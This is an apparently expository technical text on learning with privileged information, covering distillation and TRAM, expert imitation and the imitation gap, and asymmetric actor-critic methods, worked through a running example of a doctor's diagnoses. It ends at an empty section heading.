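The example of the doctor's patients shows when soft labels could help. The patients all have the same symptoms, and 60% have condition 1. Suppose that a rash appears a week later in 62.5% of them. Of the patients with the rash, 90% have condition 1, compared with 10% of those without it. A teacher using these figures gives soft labels of 0.9 and 0.1 for condition 1, which average 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6. The true labels, 1 and 0, have the same average, so the student's estimate tends toward 0.6 with either set of labels. But the soft labels vary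 less, with a variance of 0.15 compared with 0.24. With 100 patients, the student's estimate would typically be off by 3.9 percentage points instead of 4.9.

If the teacher learns these figures by counting how many of the same 100 patients had condition 1, with and without the rash, the average of its soft labels is exactly the share of those patients who had condition 1. The student could have calculated that share from the true labels, so it gains nothing. The student can gain if the rash means the same thing in patients with other symptoms, because the teacher can then learn from more cases. It can also gain from records that mention the rash but not the diagnosis, because these improve the estimate of how common the rash is. With unlimited records of that kind, the typical error for 100 diagnosed patients falls to 3 points.

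TRAM, which Collier, Jenatton and colleagues introduced in *Transfer and Marginalize* (2022), combines the teacher and student in one neural network. The network converts x into internal features and passes them to two output sections, or *heads*. In the first stage, training adjusts the features and one head, which predicts y from the features and x*. In the second stage, the features stay fixed while the other head learns to predict y from them without x*. After training, the network uses only this second head. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, explain that its output approximates the prediction one would get by averaging over the missing x*. The hope is that features learned with x* will be better than those learned without it.

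### Whether the gains come from the privileged information

Provodin and colleagues re-examined the evidence for distillation and TRAM in August 2024. They first extended an artificial experiment from the 2016 distillation work, in which x has 50 features and x* almost gives away the answer. With 200 training examples, distillation reached 95% accuracy, compared with 87% for ordinary training. The difference fell to 3 points with 500 examples, 1 point with 1,000 and zero with 2,000. Distillation did speed up learning here, but few developers will ever have such good privileged information.

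Other gains disappeared when the models trained for longer. In one experiment, the teacher saw full images of handwritten digits and the student saw versions reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. The original researchers stopped training after 50 passes through the data, when the student was performing better than a model trained without a teacher. Provodin and colleagues continued to 200 passes, and the student no longer performed better. They also point out that the teacher had needed 50 passes of its own.

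In a third experiment, on predicting the forces in a robot arm's joints, the original code divided the teacher's numerical predictions by the temperature, which pushed them towards zero. When Provodin and colleagues replaced these predictions with zeros, the student performed just as well, so the teacher's knowledge could not explain the improvement.

TRAM's inventors wanted, more specifically, to reduce the harm from careless or malicious annotators. If x* indicates which labels come from such people, the head that receives x* can use it to account for their errors. Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues also argue in *When Does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) that privileged information can explain bad labels in this way.

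In the original TRAM demonstration, 70% of the labels followed the curve sin(2πx), the other 30% were random numbers between −1 and 1, and x* marked which ones were random. Provodin and colleagues repeated it and added a version of TRAM in which zeros replaced x*. After 10 passes, the mean squared error was 0.131 for ordinary training, 0.07 for TRAM and 0.055 for TRAM with zeros. After 200 passes, all three were at 0.036 or 0.037. TRAM learned faster than ordinary training, but its two-stage design must have been responsible, since the version without privileged information did at least as well.

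None of the three recovered the original curve. They learned the average label, as one should expect from a method that averages over x*. That average is 0.7 sin(2πx) because the random labels average zero. When x* describes how a label was produced, averaging may be a mistake. The head that sees x* could recover the original curve if the developer set x* to "not random" for every prediction. That wouldn't work for the rash, because whether a patient will develop it is a fact about the patient and not about the label.

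Provodin and colleagues compared the methods on four real datasets. In the online shopping data, the task is to predict purchases, and x* records whether the customer clicked on the item or added it to a basket. The scores below are averages over ten runs. The first two rows show how well the model ranks cases, from 0 for chance to 100 for a perfect ranking, and the other two show the percentage of correct answers.

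| Task | Without x* | Distillation | TRAM | Teacher, which sees x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat purchases | 63.13 | 62.88 | 62.89 | 73.23 |
| Heart disease | 61.64 | 61.11 | 61.62 | 67.38 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.28 | 90.29 | 90.26 | 91.35 |
| Smoking or drinking | 69.05 | 69.09 | 66.54 | 73.08 |

The teacher does better on every task, so x* is clearly informative. But neither method improves meaningfully on ordinary training, and TRAM is 2.5 points worse on the last task. These results are strong evidence against using either method routinely on large datasets. They are weaker evidence against the original theory, because it predicts a gain when examples are scarce, and three of the datasets have roughly 90,000, 260,000 and 900,000 records. Provodin and colleagues say their findings do not rule out a benefit from privileged information.

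Researchers had earlier raised doubts about SVM+. Provodin and colleagues cite experiments in which it gave the same results as an ordinary SVM when the privileged information x* was random. According to Sharoni and Sabato, Lapin, Hein and Schiele showed in 2014 that giving each example its own weight in an ordinary SVM can reproduce any SVM+ solution. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' summary of that work, *Learning Using Privileged Information*, reports that weights learned from a large validation set, without any privileged features, can beat SVM+ at recognising digits.

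The evidence for learning from undiagnosed patients is harder to classify. Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022) proved that distillation can reduce estimation error in a linear model when the teacher also labels examples that have x and x* but no y. Provodin and colleagues attribute most of this benefit to the additional examples, and show that without those examples distillation is slightly worse than ordinary regression. With 100 examples, ten ordinary and ten privileged features, and equal variance from the noise and from x*, their formulas give an error of about 0.239 for distillation and 0.225 for ordinary regression. But the additional examples may be useful only because they include x*. In the doctor's case, an undiagnosed patient with the usual symptoms adds nothing to the estimate unless the record also mentions the rash.

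### Potential and realised value

Bokov and colleagues separate how much a predictor could gain if it always had x* from how much of that gain survives when x* is taken away. Their method considers a whole collection of possible predictors and gives each a weight before training. After training, the weight of predictor h is proportional to its original weight times exp(−βr(h)), where r(h) is its error on the training data and β sets how strongly errors count. Let Z be the average of exp(−βr(h)) over predictors that see only x, and let Z* be the same average over predictors that also see x*, both using the original weights. The proposed measure is

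ΔZ = log Z* − log Z.

ΔZ is positive exactly when x* lowers the average training error by enough to outweigh the added complexity, and the bound on the error is then tighter with x*. ΔZ can be estimated from the training data before fitting either weighted collection. However, a tighter bound does not prove that the true error is lower, and ΔZ does not depend on how well a particular method transfers the gain to a predictor without x*.

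The rash example shows how much the two quantities can differ. Without x*, there are two rules, always diagnose condition 1 or always diagnose condition 2, with error rates of 40% and 60%. Adding x* allows two more rules. One diagnoses condition 1 only when the rash appears and is wrong 10% of the time, and the other does the opposite and is wrong 90% of the time. If the rules in each group start with equal weights, β is 10 and the training data match these rates, ΔZ is about 2.2. The weighted average error is 42.4% without x* and 11.8% with it, a potential gain of about 31 points. To use the second set of rules without x*, the developer replaces each with the diagnosis it gives most often. The average error is then 40.1%. The rash information helped training favour the better of the two usable rules, but this achieved only about 2 points of the potential gain, and even perfect training could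 not reduce the error below 40%.

The pattern is the same on a larger scale in the shopping data, where the teacher is 10 points ahead and the students gain nothing. Bokov and colleagues report that their measure closely tracked test-time gains as the quality of x* varied. They tested it on two standard statistical methods, Gaussian mixture models and Gaussian process classifiers. Developers could use the measure to reject uninformative x*, but a high value does not guarantee that distillation will work.

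Ding and Akoglu (2026), in *Toward Privileged Foundation Models*, apply LUPI to tabular foundation models. These models train on many artificial datasets and can then use the labelled rows of a new table to predict the labels of other rows, without further training. Because the datasets are artificial, the developer knows exactly how each was generated. In a preliminary experiment on detecting outliers, they used datasets with up to 100 features, drawn from mixtures of up to five bell-shaped distributions. They compared three grades of extra information: summary statistics for the whole dataset, the true mean and variance of each distribution, and the parameters of the distribution behind each individual point.

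Models with better information learned faster and reached a lower final loss. But in this experiment, those given the true parameters in training also received them at test time, so their results show the potential value of that information. For the more relevant model, the researchers gradually replaced the true parameters during training with the model's own estimates from the table, and at test time it used only those estimates. Ding and Akoglu report that it did about as well as the model that received the true means and variances.

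The final loss fell as well as the training time, which is consistent with the limit in the rash example. A table of data contains a lot of evidence about how it was generated, and a model with a limited number of layers may not extract all of it. Training the model to estimate the parameters can bring it closer to the best prediction from x. The doctor's patients have identical symptoms, so their records contain nothing more to extract.

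### The uncertainty that remains

The lowest error rate a program can achieve on cases where it sees only x is 1 − max P(y | x), where the maximum is over the possible labels. For the doctor's patients, this is 40%. The formula does not involve x*, so privileged information can help a program reach this limit sooner but cannot lower it. In this respect LUPI is safer than copying the colleague who names the best drug, because the program is predicting a fact, and the correct probability of that fact given x is the same whether or not anyone records x* during training.

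But the doctor also needs to know how probable the most likely diagnosis is, because her choice between drugs A and C depends on it. Some LUPI methods can distort this probability without changing the diagnosis. For example, with T = 2, soft labels of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, and a student that learned only from them would learn a probability of 0.56 instead of 0.6.

Methods that discount hard examples can do more damage. In the version of LUPI that Sharoni and Sabato analyse, the correcting function marks some training examples to be ignored, and the penalty for ignoring an example is the same as for misclassifying it. Suppose x* reveals the true condition of 100 patients, of whom 60 have condition 1. If the program diagnoses condition 1 for everyone, training could ignore most of the other 40 patients without increasing the total penalty. Ignoring 34 of them would not change the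 program's diagnoses, but 91% of the remaining patients would have condition 1. A developer who estimated the probability of condition 1 from those patients would put it above 0.9, high enough for the doctor to give drug A to patients who should get C. The developer can catch this error by comparing the program's probabilities with the outcomes in a complete set of records, including the patients ignored in training.

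## Imitating an expert who can see more

The right action depends on what the agent knows, whereas a diagnosis is right or wrong regardless of who makes it. This matters in robotics and driving, where developers often train an expert policy on the full state of a simulator and then have it label the right actions for a student that sees only camera images or other partial observations. This method, called *expert distillation*, splits a hard problem in two. The expert learns to act from the simulator's state, so it doesn't have to interpret images. The student must learn to interpret images, but it can copy the expert's actions instead of discovering good behaviour by trial and error.

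Developers can collect the labels in two ways. In *behaviour cloning*, the student trains on recordings of the expert at work. In *DAgger*, short for "data aggregation", the student increasingly acts during training, and the expert labels each situation the student reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The student also learns how to act after its own mistakes, which a good expert's recordings rarely contain. With either method, the expert uses the full state to choose each label.

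### The frozen lake

Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, show what can go wrong in a small grid that represents a frozen lake. The agent has to reach a goal on the far side. One of the nine interior squares, chosen at random, is weak ice. Every step subtracts 2 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 20, and stepping on the weak ice subtracts 100. The expert knows where the weak ice is, but the image the student sees does not show it. The student should therefore walk around the lake, but it learns to cross because the expert always does.

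The averages that Warrington and colleagues report fit a five-by-five grid with the start and the goal in the middle of opposite sides. A straight crossing then takes four steps and earns 20 − 8 = 12. A third of the time the weak ice is in the way, and the expert steps round it, which takes two more steps and earns 8. The expert's average is about 10.7. A student that can't see the weak ice and walks straight across also earns 12 two thirds of the time, but otherwise it falls in and ends with about −104, so it averages about −26.7. Walking round the edge takes eight steps and always earns 4. For the student, walking straight across would be better on average only if the chance of falling in were below about 7%, and here it is 33%.

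The student's mistake comes from averaging, as it did with the colleague who names the best drug. Its policy becomes

π_copy(a | h) = Σₛ b(s | h) π_E(a | s).

where π_E is the expert's policy and b(s | h) is the student's belief. On the lake, the sum runs over the nine positions of the weak ice. The expert does not walk round the edge for any of them, because one step to the side is always enough, so the labels never demonstrate the safe route. With numerical actions, such as steering angles, a student that minimises squared error learns the average angle. If the expert steers left round some obstacles and right round others, and the student cannot tell them apart, the average may be straight ahead.

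Researchers call the resulting shortfall the *imitation gap*, but they define it in different ways. Weihs and colleagues apply the term to any difference between the student's policy and the expert's. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, measure it as the expert's average reward per step minus the student's. For choosing a training method, it helps to split the difference in total reward:

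J(π_E) − J(π_copy) = [J(π_E) − J(π\*)] + [J(π\*) − J(π_copy)],

where J is the average total reward and π\* is the best policy that uses only the student's history. The first bracket is the price of seeing less, which no training method can remove. The second is the loss caused by copying.

### Actions the expert never needs

Warrington and colleagues' other grid, Tiger Door, has a goal and a hazard, and the student cannot tell at first which is which. Pressing a button reveals the answer but requires a short detour. The expert already knows, so it goes straight to the goal. The student learns to go straight to one of the two places without pressing the button.

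| Average total reward | Frozen Lake | Tiger Door |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10.66 | 6 |
| Best policy for the student | 4 | 2 |
| Copy of the expert | −26.6 | −54 |
| Price of seeing less | 6.66 | 4 |
| Loss caused by copying | 30.6 | 56 |

In Tiger Door, the detour would have lowered the student's reward by only 4 compared with the expert's.

The button is missing from the labels for the same reason as the doctor's test, and an action the expert never takes has zero probability in π_copy. More data, a longer memory or a larger network cannot change this. DAgger cannot change it either, although it can teach the student what to do with information it already has. For example, if the student happened to press the button, the expert's labels from then on would show it how to reach the goal.

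Copying can also stop a student from finding out something that ordinary movement would reveal. Weihs and colleagues describe a corridor with a goal at one end, equally likely to be the left or the right. The student starts in the middle and can see only a short distance, while the expert walks directly to the goal. A student that copies the expert moves left or right at random at each step until it sees an end of the corridor. If each end is 10 squares away and the student can see one square, it needs 91 steps on average to reach the goal. A student that picked a direction and turned back if it was wrong would need 19 on average.

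In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the expert and the student could see. Students did almost as well as possible when the expert could see exactly as far as they could. They did much worse when the expert could see even slightly farther, although the largest differences in range did not always produce the worst students.

### When the history reveals the state

Copying the expert is safe if the student can work out everything that affects the expert's choice. Cai and colleagues prove that informative observations are not enough. They use a number γ to measure how well observations distinguish states, with γ = 1 when each observation reveals the state. For any γ between 0 and 1, they construct a one-step problem with two states, two observations and two actions in which a student that copies the expert earns at least (1 − ε)(1 − γ)/4 less reward than the best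 possible student, even with unlimited data. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the loss at γ = 0.6 can be about 0.1 out of a maximum reward of 1.

Cai and colleagues then identify a requirement that does make copying work, the *deterministic filter condition*. The first observation must reveal the initial state. After that, the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the new state:

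sₜ = ψₜ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).

A student that knows the function ψ can then track the state from the beginning. A robot with a known starting position and perfectly predictable movements meets the condition even if its sensors are useless, because it can work out its position from its own actions. The condition also holds for systems where the last k observations and actions always reveal the state.

Their method learns ψ from the simulator's records and feeds the reconstructed state to the expert's policy. If the reconstruction is wrong in at most a fraction ε of episodes, the student loses at most Hε, where H is the number of steps and each step is worth at most 1. The number of training episodes needed grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Without access to the true states, it can grow as Aᵏ, where A is the number of actions, which is about a million for four actions and k = 10.

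Neither of Warrington and colleagues' grids meets the condition, because the first image does not reveal the hazard.

### Learning the hidden fact along the way

In many tasks the student starts out uncertain but soon has enough evidence to act as the expert would. Swamy and colleagues study tasks with a hidden *context*, a fact that stays the same for a whole episode. In their simplest example, one of five levers is correct. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The student sees a plus or a minus after each pull, but this feedback is sometimes wrong. The student can keep trying, and a wrong pull has no lasting consequences.

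Behaviour cloning can still fail here. In the expert's recordings, an earlier pull is strong evidence about which lever is correct, so the student learns to rely on earlier pulls. When it acts alone, its first pull is random, but it treats that pull as if the expert had made it.

Suppose there are five levers, the expert pulls the correct one 95% of the time, and the feedback is right 70% of the time. The student pulls a lever at random and gets negative feedback. The probability that this lever is correct is now 0.3/(0.3 + 4 × 0.7), or about 10%. A student that treats the pull as the expert's would put it at 89%. It therefore pulls the same lever again, and after more negative feedback its estimate rises to 99.6%. Swamy and colleagues call this *latching*. In one of their settings, the student still chose the correct lever only a fifth of the time after 2,000 steps. Training on the student's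 own behaviour, as DAgger does, avoids the problem because the student learns that its own pulls are not evidence of which lever is correct. It matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information.

Swamy and colleagues' general guarantee requires that the history eventually identifies the context and that the student can recover from mistakes. Over a long episode, the average imitation gap is then at most the student's eventual error in matching the expert, multiplied by the reward lost in recovering from a mistake. For behaviour cloning, the corresponding upper limit adds up the errors from the whole episode, and they prove that the student does lose that much in some problems.

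They also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert could see. One student received a signal showing whether it was above or below the target. Adding the last five steps to its input made behaviour cloning worse, but caused no sharp decline with DAgger.

The guarantee is about the average over a long episode, so early losses barely affect it. That is reasonable for a robot that stumbles for a second and then runs for an hour. It is of little use to a doctor who gives each patient one drug, and of no use to an agent that has fallen through the ice and cannot recover.

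### Correcting the imitation gap

Even when copying leads to the wrong policy, it usually gives the student a fast start. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) reports that DAgger learned much faster at first than reinforcement learning with a better-informed critic, but levelled off at a lower performance in every environment. Developers therefore often begin with imitation and switch to reinforcement learning later. Weihs and colleagues warn that this can be worse than not imitating at all. In their Poisoned Doors game, the student would first have to unlearn opening the doors that need no code, and then find the code for the other door by chance.

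Their alternative, ADVISOR, decides how much to imitate separately for each situation. It trains an auxiliary policy only to copy the expert, using the student's observations. If this policy predicts the expert's action well, the student imitates. Otherwise it learns mostly from reward. The training penalty is

w × (imitation penalty) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement learning penalty), with w = exp(−αd),

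where d measures how far the auxiliary policy is from the expert and α sets how quickly imitation gives way to reward. If the expert always takes one action and the auxiliary policy gives that action probability p, then w = pᵅ. With α = 4, w is 0.96 when p is 0.99 and only 0.06 when p is 0.5.

In Poisoned Doors, ADVISOR earned 1 point, the most available to a student that cannot see which door is best. Pure imitation earned −0.59, pure reinforcement learning earned 0, and no other combination of the two earned more than 0. In a more realistic test, where an agent had to reach a given point inside a simulated building, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. When the agent had to find a named object instead, reinforcement learning finished slightly ahead, at 31.6% compared with ADVISOR's 29.9%. But ADVISOR learned faster.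 After a tenth of the training, it succeeded 22.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for reinforcement learning.

This approach can fail when a student predicts the expert's action perfectly but needs to do something else. Suppose the button in Tiger Door were beside a corridor that led to both possible goals. The expert would always walk down the corridor, the auxiliary policy would predict this without error, and w would be 1. The student would then imitate the expert and walk past the button.

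Warrington and colleagues change the expert instead. Their method, A2D, alternates between training the student to copy the expert and adjusting the expert to increase the reward the student earns. On the lake, a student that copies an expert crossing safely falls in, so the adjustments push the expert towards walking round, even though it can see the weak ice. In both grids, A2D was the only method that reliably found the best policy for the student. Ordinary reinforcement learning from images did not find a good policy in the time allowed. A2D needs an expert that developers can retrain, so the expert can't be a human or a fixed planning program.

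*Uncertainty-Sensitive Privileged Learning*, a method presented at NeurIPS 2025, also changes the expert, by making it act within the student's uncertainty. A Bayesian approach keeps the expert unchanged and adds exploration to what the student learns from it. The student treats the demonstrations as evidence about which outcomes are good, then plans with its own uncertainty in mind, so it can choose to press a button that the expert never pressed. But the demonstrations contain no evidence about the penalty for pressing the button, so the developer has to assume one.

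### Predictable and random dynamics

These remedies add work, so it helps to know when plain copying is good enough. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compares plain copying with reinforcement learning that uses no privileged information, on tasks where recent observations reveal most of the state but not all of it. For example, a camera image of a walking figure shows the angles of its joints but not how fast they are turning. When the researchers trained a network to predict the state from images, its error was 0.006 for the angle of the left elbow and 0.82 for the angular velocity of the left ankle, on a scale where always guessing the average would score about 1.

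In one theoretical model, each observation identifies the state with probability at least 1 − δ and may otherwise be misleading. How closely the student can match the expert depends on whether the state changes predictably. Suppose there are two equally likely states and a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. If the state never changes, three matching readings leave only a 0.14% chance of error. If the state is redrawn at random before every reading, old readings are useless and the chance of error stays at 10%. If the expert also acts differently in the two states, a student that acts on its latest reading will differ from the expert about 10 times in 100 steps.

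For predictable dynamics, Song and colleagues prove that a student trained with a version of DAgger falls short of the expert by at most

O(δ) + 2H√S (8δ)^(L/2),

where H is the number of steps, S is the number of states and L is the number of recent observations the student uses. The O(δ) term, a constant multiple of δ, comes mainly from the early steps, before the student has seen much, and does not grow with the length of the episode. The other term shrinks as the student's memory gets longer. With δ = 0.02, each extra observation multiplies it by 0.4.

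With random dynamics, a longer memory may not help. Song and colleagues construct a problem in which the student's behaviour differs from the expert's by an amount proportional to δH, up to a maximum, whatever the value of L. A policy trained on reward faces the same uncertainty, so this result alone does not prove that reinforcement learning would get more reward. But such a policy does not have to match the expert, so it can choose a compromise, like drug C, that the expert would never choose.

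The experiments fit this account. Song and colleagues trained students to control a simulated walker, dog and humanoid from images. When the dynamics were predictable, DAgger matched or beat reinforcement learning on all three tasks and took less computing time. Behaviour cloning was competitive only on the walker, the easiest task.

The researchers then added random noise to each motor command, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Reinforcement learning did better than DAgger at the higher noise levels, and its advantage generally grew with the noise. Giving the student more recent images sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help DAgger. The noise was artificial, so these results do not show how much randomness from real motors or terrain would make copying the worse choice.

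### Why a clumsier expert can teach better

Uncertainty about the state does no harm if the expert would act in the same way in every state the student considers possible. Song and colleagues therefore measure how well the student could predict the expert's action,

E[1 − maxₐ Σₛ b(s | h) π_E(a | s)],

instead of how well it could predict the state. A developer can reduce this error by training an expert whose actions vary less between similar states.

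They do this by adding motor noise while training the expert. An expert with perfect control can take a route that leaves no room for error, and may take a very different route if an obstacle moves slightly. An expert whose movements are unreliable has to choose actions that still work when they go slightly wrong, and such actions are more likely to suit several nearby states. On the frozen lake, an expert that sometimes slipped sideways would have reason to stay further from the weak ice, and with enough slipping it might walk round the lake.

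Song and colleagues trained experts with motor noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5 and had students copy them in an environment where the noise was 0.2. Students of some experts trained with more noise than this earned more reward than students of the expert trained at 0.2, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. Experts whose actions were easier to predict generally produced better students. When the students' environment had no motor noise, the best teacher was an expert trained without noise. Too much noise can also do harm, because the expert may no longer have any action that is safe in every case and may start to choose very differently from one state to the next.

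Adding motor noise is simpler than A2D because the developer changes the expert once, before the student starts to learn. But the noise makes the expert cautious only about its own movements. In Tiger Door, an expert with unreliable motors would still know where the goal was, so it would have no reason to press the button.

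## Asymmetric actor-critic: a better-informed critic for a less-informed agent

Developers can avoid the loss caused by copying an expert if they give the privileged information to the critic instead. The agent then learns from the results of its own actions. This method is called *asymmetric actor-critic* because the actor and the critic receive different inputs.

In one training step, an agent with history h takes action a, earns reward r and arrives at a new history. The simulator also records the true state before and after. The critic V̂ estimates the future reward at both moments, and the difference between what happened and what the critic predicted is the *temporal-difference error*:

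δ = r + γV̂(next) − V̂(now).

Training then moves the actor's parameters in the direction γᵗ δ ∇log π(a | h), which makes action a more likely after history h if δ is positive and less likely if δ is negative. It also adjusts V̂(now) to make δ² smaller, while treating V̂(next) as fixed.

Suppose the critic's estimate for a new patient is 60 and the doctor's program gives drug C. The reward is 80 and the case ends, so δ is 20 and drug C becomes more likely. If the program runs the test instead and the critic's estimate rises to 90 after the result, then δ = −5 + 90 − 60 = 25. The test becomes more likely even though its immediate reward is negative. After training, the developer discards the critic and keeps the policy, which does not use the state.

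The inputs to V̂ can be the history, the state or both, and this choice determines whether the method works for an agent that has to gather information.

### The first robot experiments

*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* introduced the method to robotics in 2017. The actor received colour-and-depth images of 100 by 100 pixels, and the critic received the positions and velocities of the robot's joints and of a block on a table. The researchers also used hindsight experience replay, which reuses failed attempts as if whatever the robot achieved had been its goal. They randomised the textures, lighting and camera position in the simulator so that the policy would also work with a real camera.

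They then ran the policies on a real robot arm, which had to pick up a block, push it forward, or move it to a target. It succeeded in all 15 attempts, five for each task. When the critic also had to work from images, the arm failed all 15. A student trained with DAgger to copy an expert that used the full state succeeded three times. The arm also failed every time when the researchers left out either hindsight experience replay or all visual randomisation, so the better-informed critic was essential here but not enough by itself.

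These tasks involved very little hidden information. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2022) points out that each image showed almost the whole workspace, with nothing blocking the view. A single image does not show speed, but in the simplest simulated task the agent set a particle's velocity directly, so it did not need to know the particle's current speed. The critic's main advantage was that it did not have to learn to interpret images.

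Baisero and Amato prove that a critic can safely use the state alone when each image corresponds to exactly one state and the policy uses only the latest image. They describe such a problem as an MDP in disguise.

### Why the state alone is not enough

A critic that receives only the state is meant to learn V(s), the average future reward from state s. For an agent with memory, this is generally not a definite number. The agent's next action depends on its history, so calculating V(s) requires the probability of each action in that state:

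Pr(a | s) = Σ_h Pr(h | s) π(a | h).

The sum covers histories of every length that could have led to s, but Pr(h | s) is defined only at a given time step. At step 3 it is a distribution over histories of length 3, and at step 4 it is a distribution over histories of length 4. The model does not define a distribution over histories of all lengths.

Suppose a program always tests the patient and then gives the matching drug. For a patient with condition 1, its expected return is 95 before the test and 100 after it. The state is the same at both moments, because the patient still has condition 1 and has not had a drug. Training will therefore move the critic's value for that state to a number in between, depending on how often each moment appears in the data. Baisero and Amato warn that the critic's target can keep shifting as the data change, but say the effects are not always catastrophic.

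Developers can make V(s) well-defined, for example by also giving the critic the time. V(s) may still be *biased*, which means its average over the belief differs from V(h), the value the policy gradient requires. Baisero and Amato prove this by considering two histories that lead to the same belief but to different behaviour. In the doctor's problem, waiting a day reveals nothing, so the belief stays at 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose a half-trained program tests new patients but gives drug C to those who have waited. Its expected return is 95 for a new patient and 80 for one who has waited. Averaging V(s) over the belief gives the same number in both cases, so the average cannot equal both 95 and 80.

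Knowing the time would separate these two histories, but not two histories of the same length. In one of Baisero and Amato's test tasks, an agent can turn left four times or right four times and end up with the same information, but its policy may treat the two histories differently.

Bias can occur even when the agent has no memory. In another of their examples, the state is good or bad with equal probability and never changes. The good state always produces the observation "good", and the bad state produces "good" or "bad" at random. The agent repeats the latest observation and earns 1 whenever it chooses "good". If γ is 0.9, the good state is worth 10 and the bad state 5. After a single "good" observation, the probability of the good state is two thirds, so the state values average 8.33. The true value is 8.5, because the agent is now certain to choose "good", whereas the bad state's value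 is calculated with only a 50% chance of that choice.

### Adding the history

Baisero and Amato's solution is to give the critic both inputs. V(h, s) is the average future reward for an agent with history h when the true state is s. The history determines how the agent will behave, and the state determines how the environment will respond. They prove that

V(h) = E[V(h, s) | h] = Σₛ b(s | h) V(h, s).

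The proof is short. To average over everything that could happen after history h, one can first average over what could happen from each possible state, and then average those results using the probabilities of the states. The same reasoning gives Q(h, a) = E[Q(h, s, a) | h], which leads to the *asymmetric policy gradient*:

∇J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Q(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ].

This equals the ordinary policy gradient, because averaging Q over the hidden state gives Q(h, a), just as the hidden state averages out when a verdict serves as the reward. The agent chose its action without seeing the state, so the action adds no evidence about the state, and the average uses the probabilities in the belief.

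Q(h, s, a) is also the reward that the agent will earn by continuing with its own policy. The critic uses a patient's true condition to predict what will happen to them, but it does not assume that the program will have that information tomorrow, so it avoids the error that makes QMDP wait forever.

Suppose the program now gives drug A to almost everyone and occasionally tries drug C. A critic that receives only the history estimates 20 for every new patient. One that also receives the condition estimates 100 for condition 1 and −100 for condition 2. The table shows the resulting values of δ.

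| Drug and condition | Critic with history only | Critic with history and condition |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A, condition 1 (0.6) | +80 | 0 |
| Drug A, condition 2 (0.4) | −120 | 0 |
| Drug A, average | 0 | 0 |
| Drug C, condition 1 (0.6) | +60 | −20 |
| Drug C, condition 2 (0.4) | +60 | +180 |
| Drug C, average | +60 | +60 |

Both critics push the program towards drug C equally hard on average. With the better-informed critic, drug C becomes less likely after each patient with condition 1, because drug A would have been better for that patient. Patients with condition 2 produce a much larger push towards drug C, which more than makes up for this.

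The extra information also moves noise from the critic's estimates to the actor's updates. Drug A's results vary so much that, after 100 patients, a critic with only the history would typically misjudge its value by about 10 points. A critic that also receives the condition needs only one patient with each condition to learn both values exactly. But with this critic, the actor's updates for drug C vary from patient to patient, while with the history-only critic they are always the same. Baisero and Amato expect this kind of noise to shrink as the agent learns to gather information, because V(h, s) equals V(h) once the agent is certain of the state.

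### Heaven, hell and the priest

In Heaven-Hell, a standard test problem, an agent moves through corridors that lead to a fork. One exit leads to heaven and a reward of 1, and the other leads to hell and a reward of -1. The agent cannot tell them apart, but a priest at another dead end will reveal which is which. The agent should visit the priest, return to the fork and take the exit to heaven.

The state consists only of the agent's position and the location of heaven, so a critic that receives only the state must give the fork the same value whether or not the agent has visited the priest. Suppose the agent turns left if it has not visited the priest and goes to heaven if it has. The table shows the correct values at the fork for each kind of critic, ignoring the discount. The state-only values assume that both situations are equally common in training.

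| Situation at the fork | History and state | History only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not asked, heaven on the left | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Has not asked, heaven on the right | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has asked, heaven on the left | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Has asked, heaven on the right | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Asking the priest raises the agent's expected reward from 0 to 1. Both critics that receive the history can reflect this gain, but the state-only critic cannot. If a trip from the fork to the priest and back takes k steps and earns no reward, the discounted sum of the state-only critic's temporal-difference errors is γᵏV̂(end) − V̂(start). The two estimates are equal because the trip ends in the same state it started in. With γ = 0.99, k = 10 and an estimate of 0.5, the sum is about −0.05, so training slightly discourages the trip however well the agent would use the answer.

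This happens because δ uses the critic's next estimate in place of the rewards that actually follow. If the developer waited until the end of the episode and used the actual total reward minus V̂(s), the state-only critic would cause no bias. V̂(s) does not depend on the agent's choice of action, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. But actual totals are noisy, which is a large part of why developers use a critic.

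Baisero and Amato compared the three kinds of critic on eight navigation tasks that require an agent to find information or remember it. For each method and task, they tried 45 combinations of training settings and ran each combination 20 times. Including two further methods that remembered only the last two or four steps, they did 36,000 runs.

| Task | What the agent must find out or remember | History only | State only | History and state |
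|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven-Hell (two sizes) | Which exit leads to heaven | Failed | Failed | Learned |
| Shopping (two sizes) | Where an item is | Learned | Slow and worse | Best |
| Car-Flag | Which end of a line is good | Failed | Learned | Learned |
| Cleaner | Which parts of a maze are clean | Learned | Learned, then collapsed | Learned |
| Memory-Four-Rooms (two sizes) | The colour of the right exit | Learned | Failed | Learned |

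Only the critic with both inputs did well on every task. At the fork in the larger version of Heaven-Hell, the state-only critic gave the same value estimates before and after the visit to the priest, as it must, while the critic with both inputs gave higher estimates after the visit.

Car-Flag is an exception to the pattern. Its agent has to drive past a marker to learn which end of the line is good, yet the state-only critic did as well as the one with both inputs. This may be because a car moving along a line often passes the marker by chance. A critic that cannot reward information-gathering may do little harm if the agent comes across the information anyway.

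### Does the state add information?

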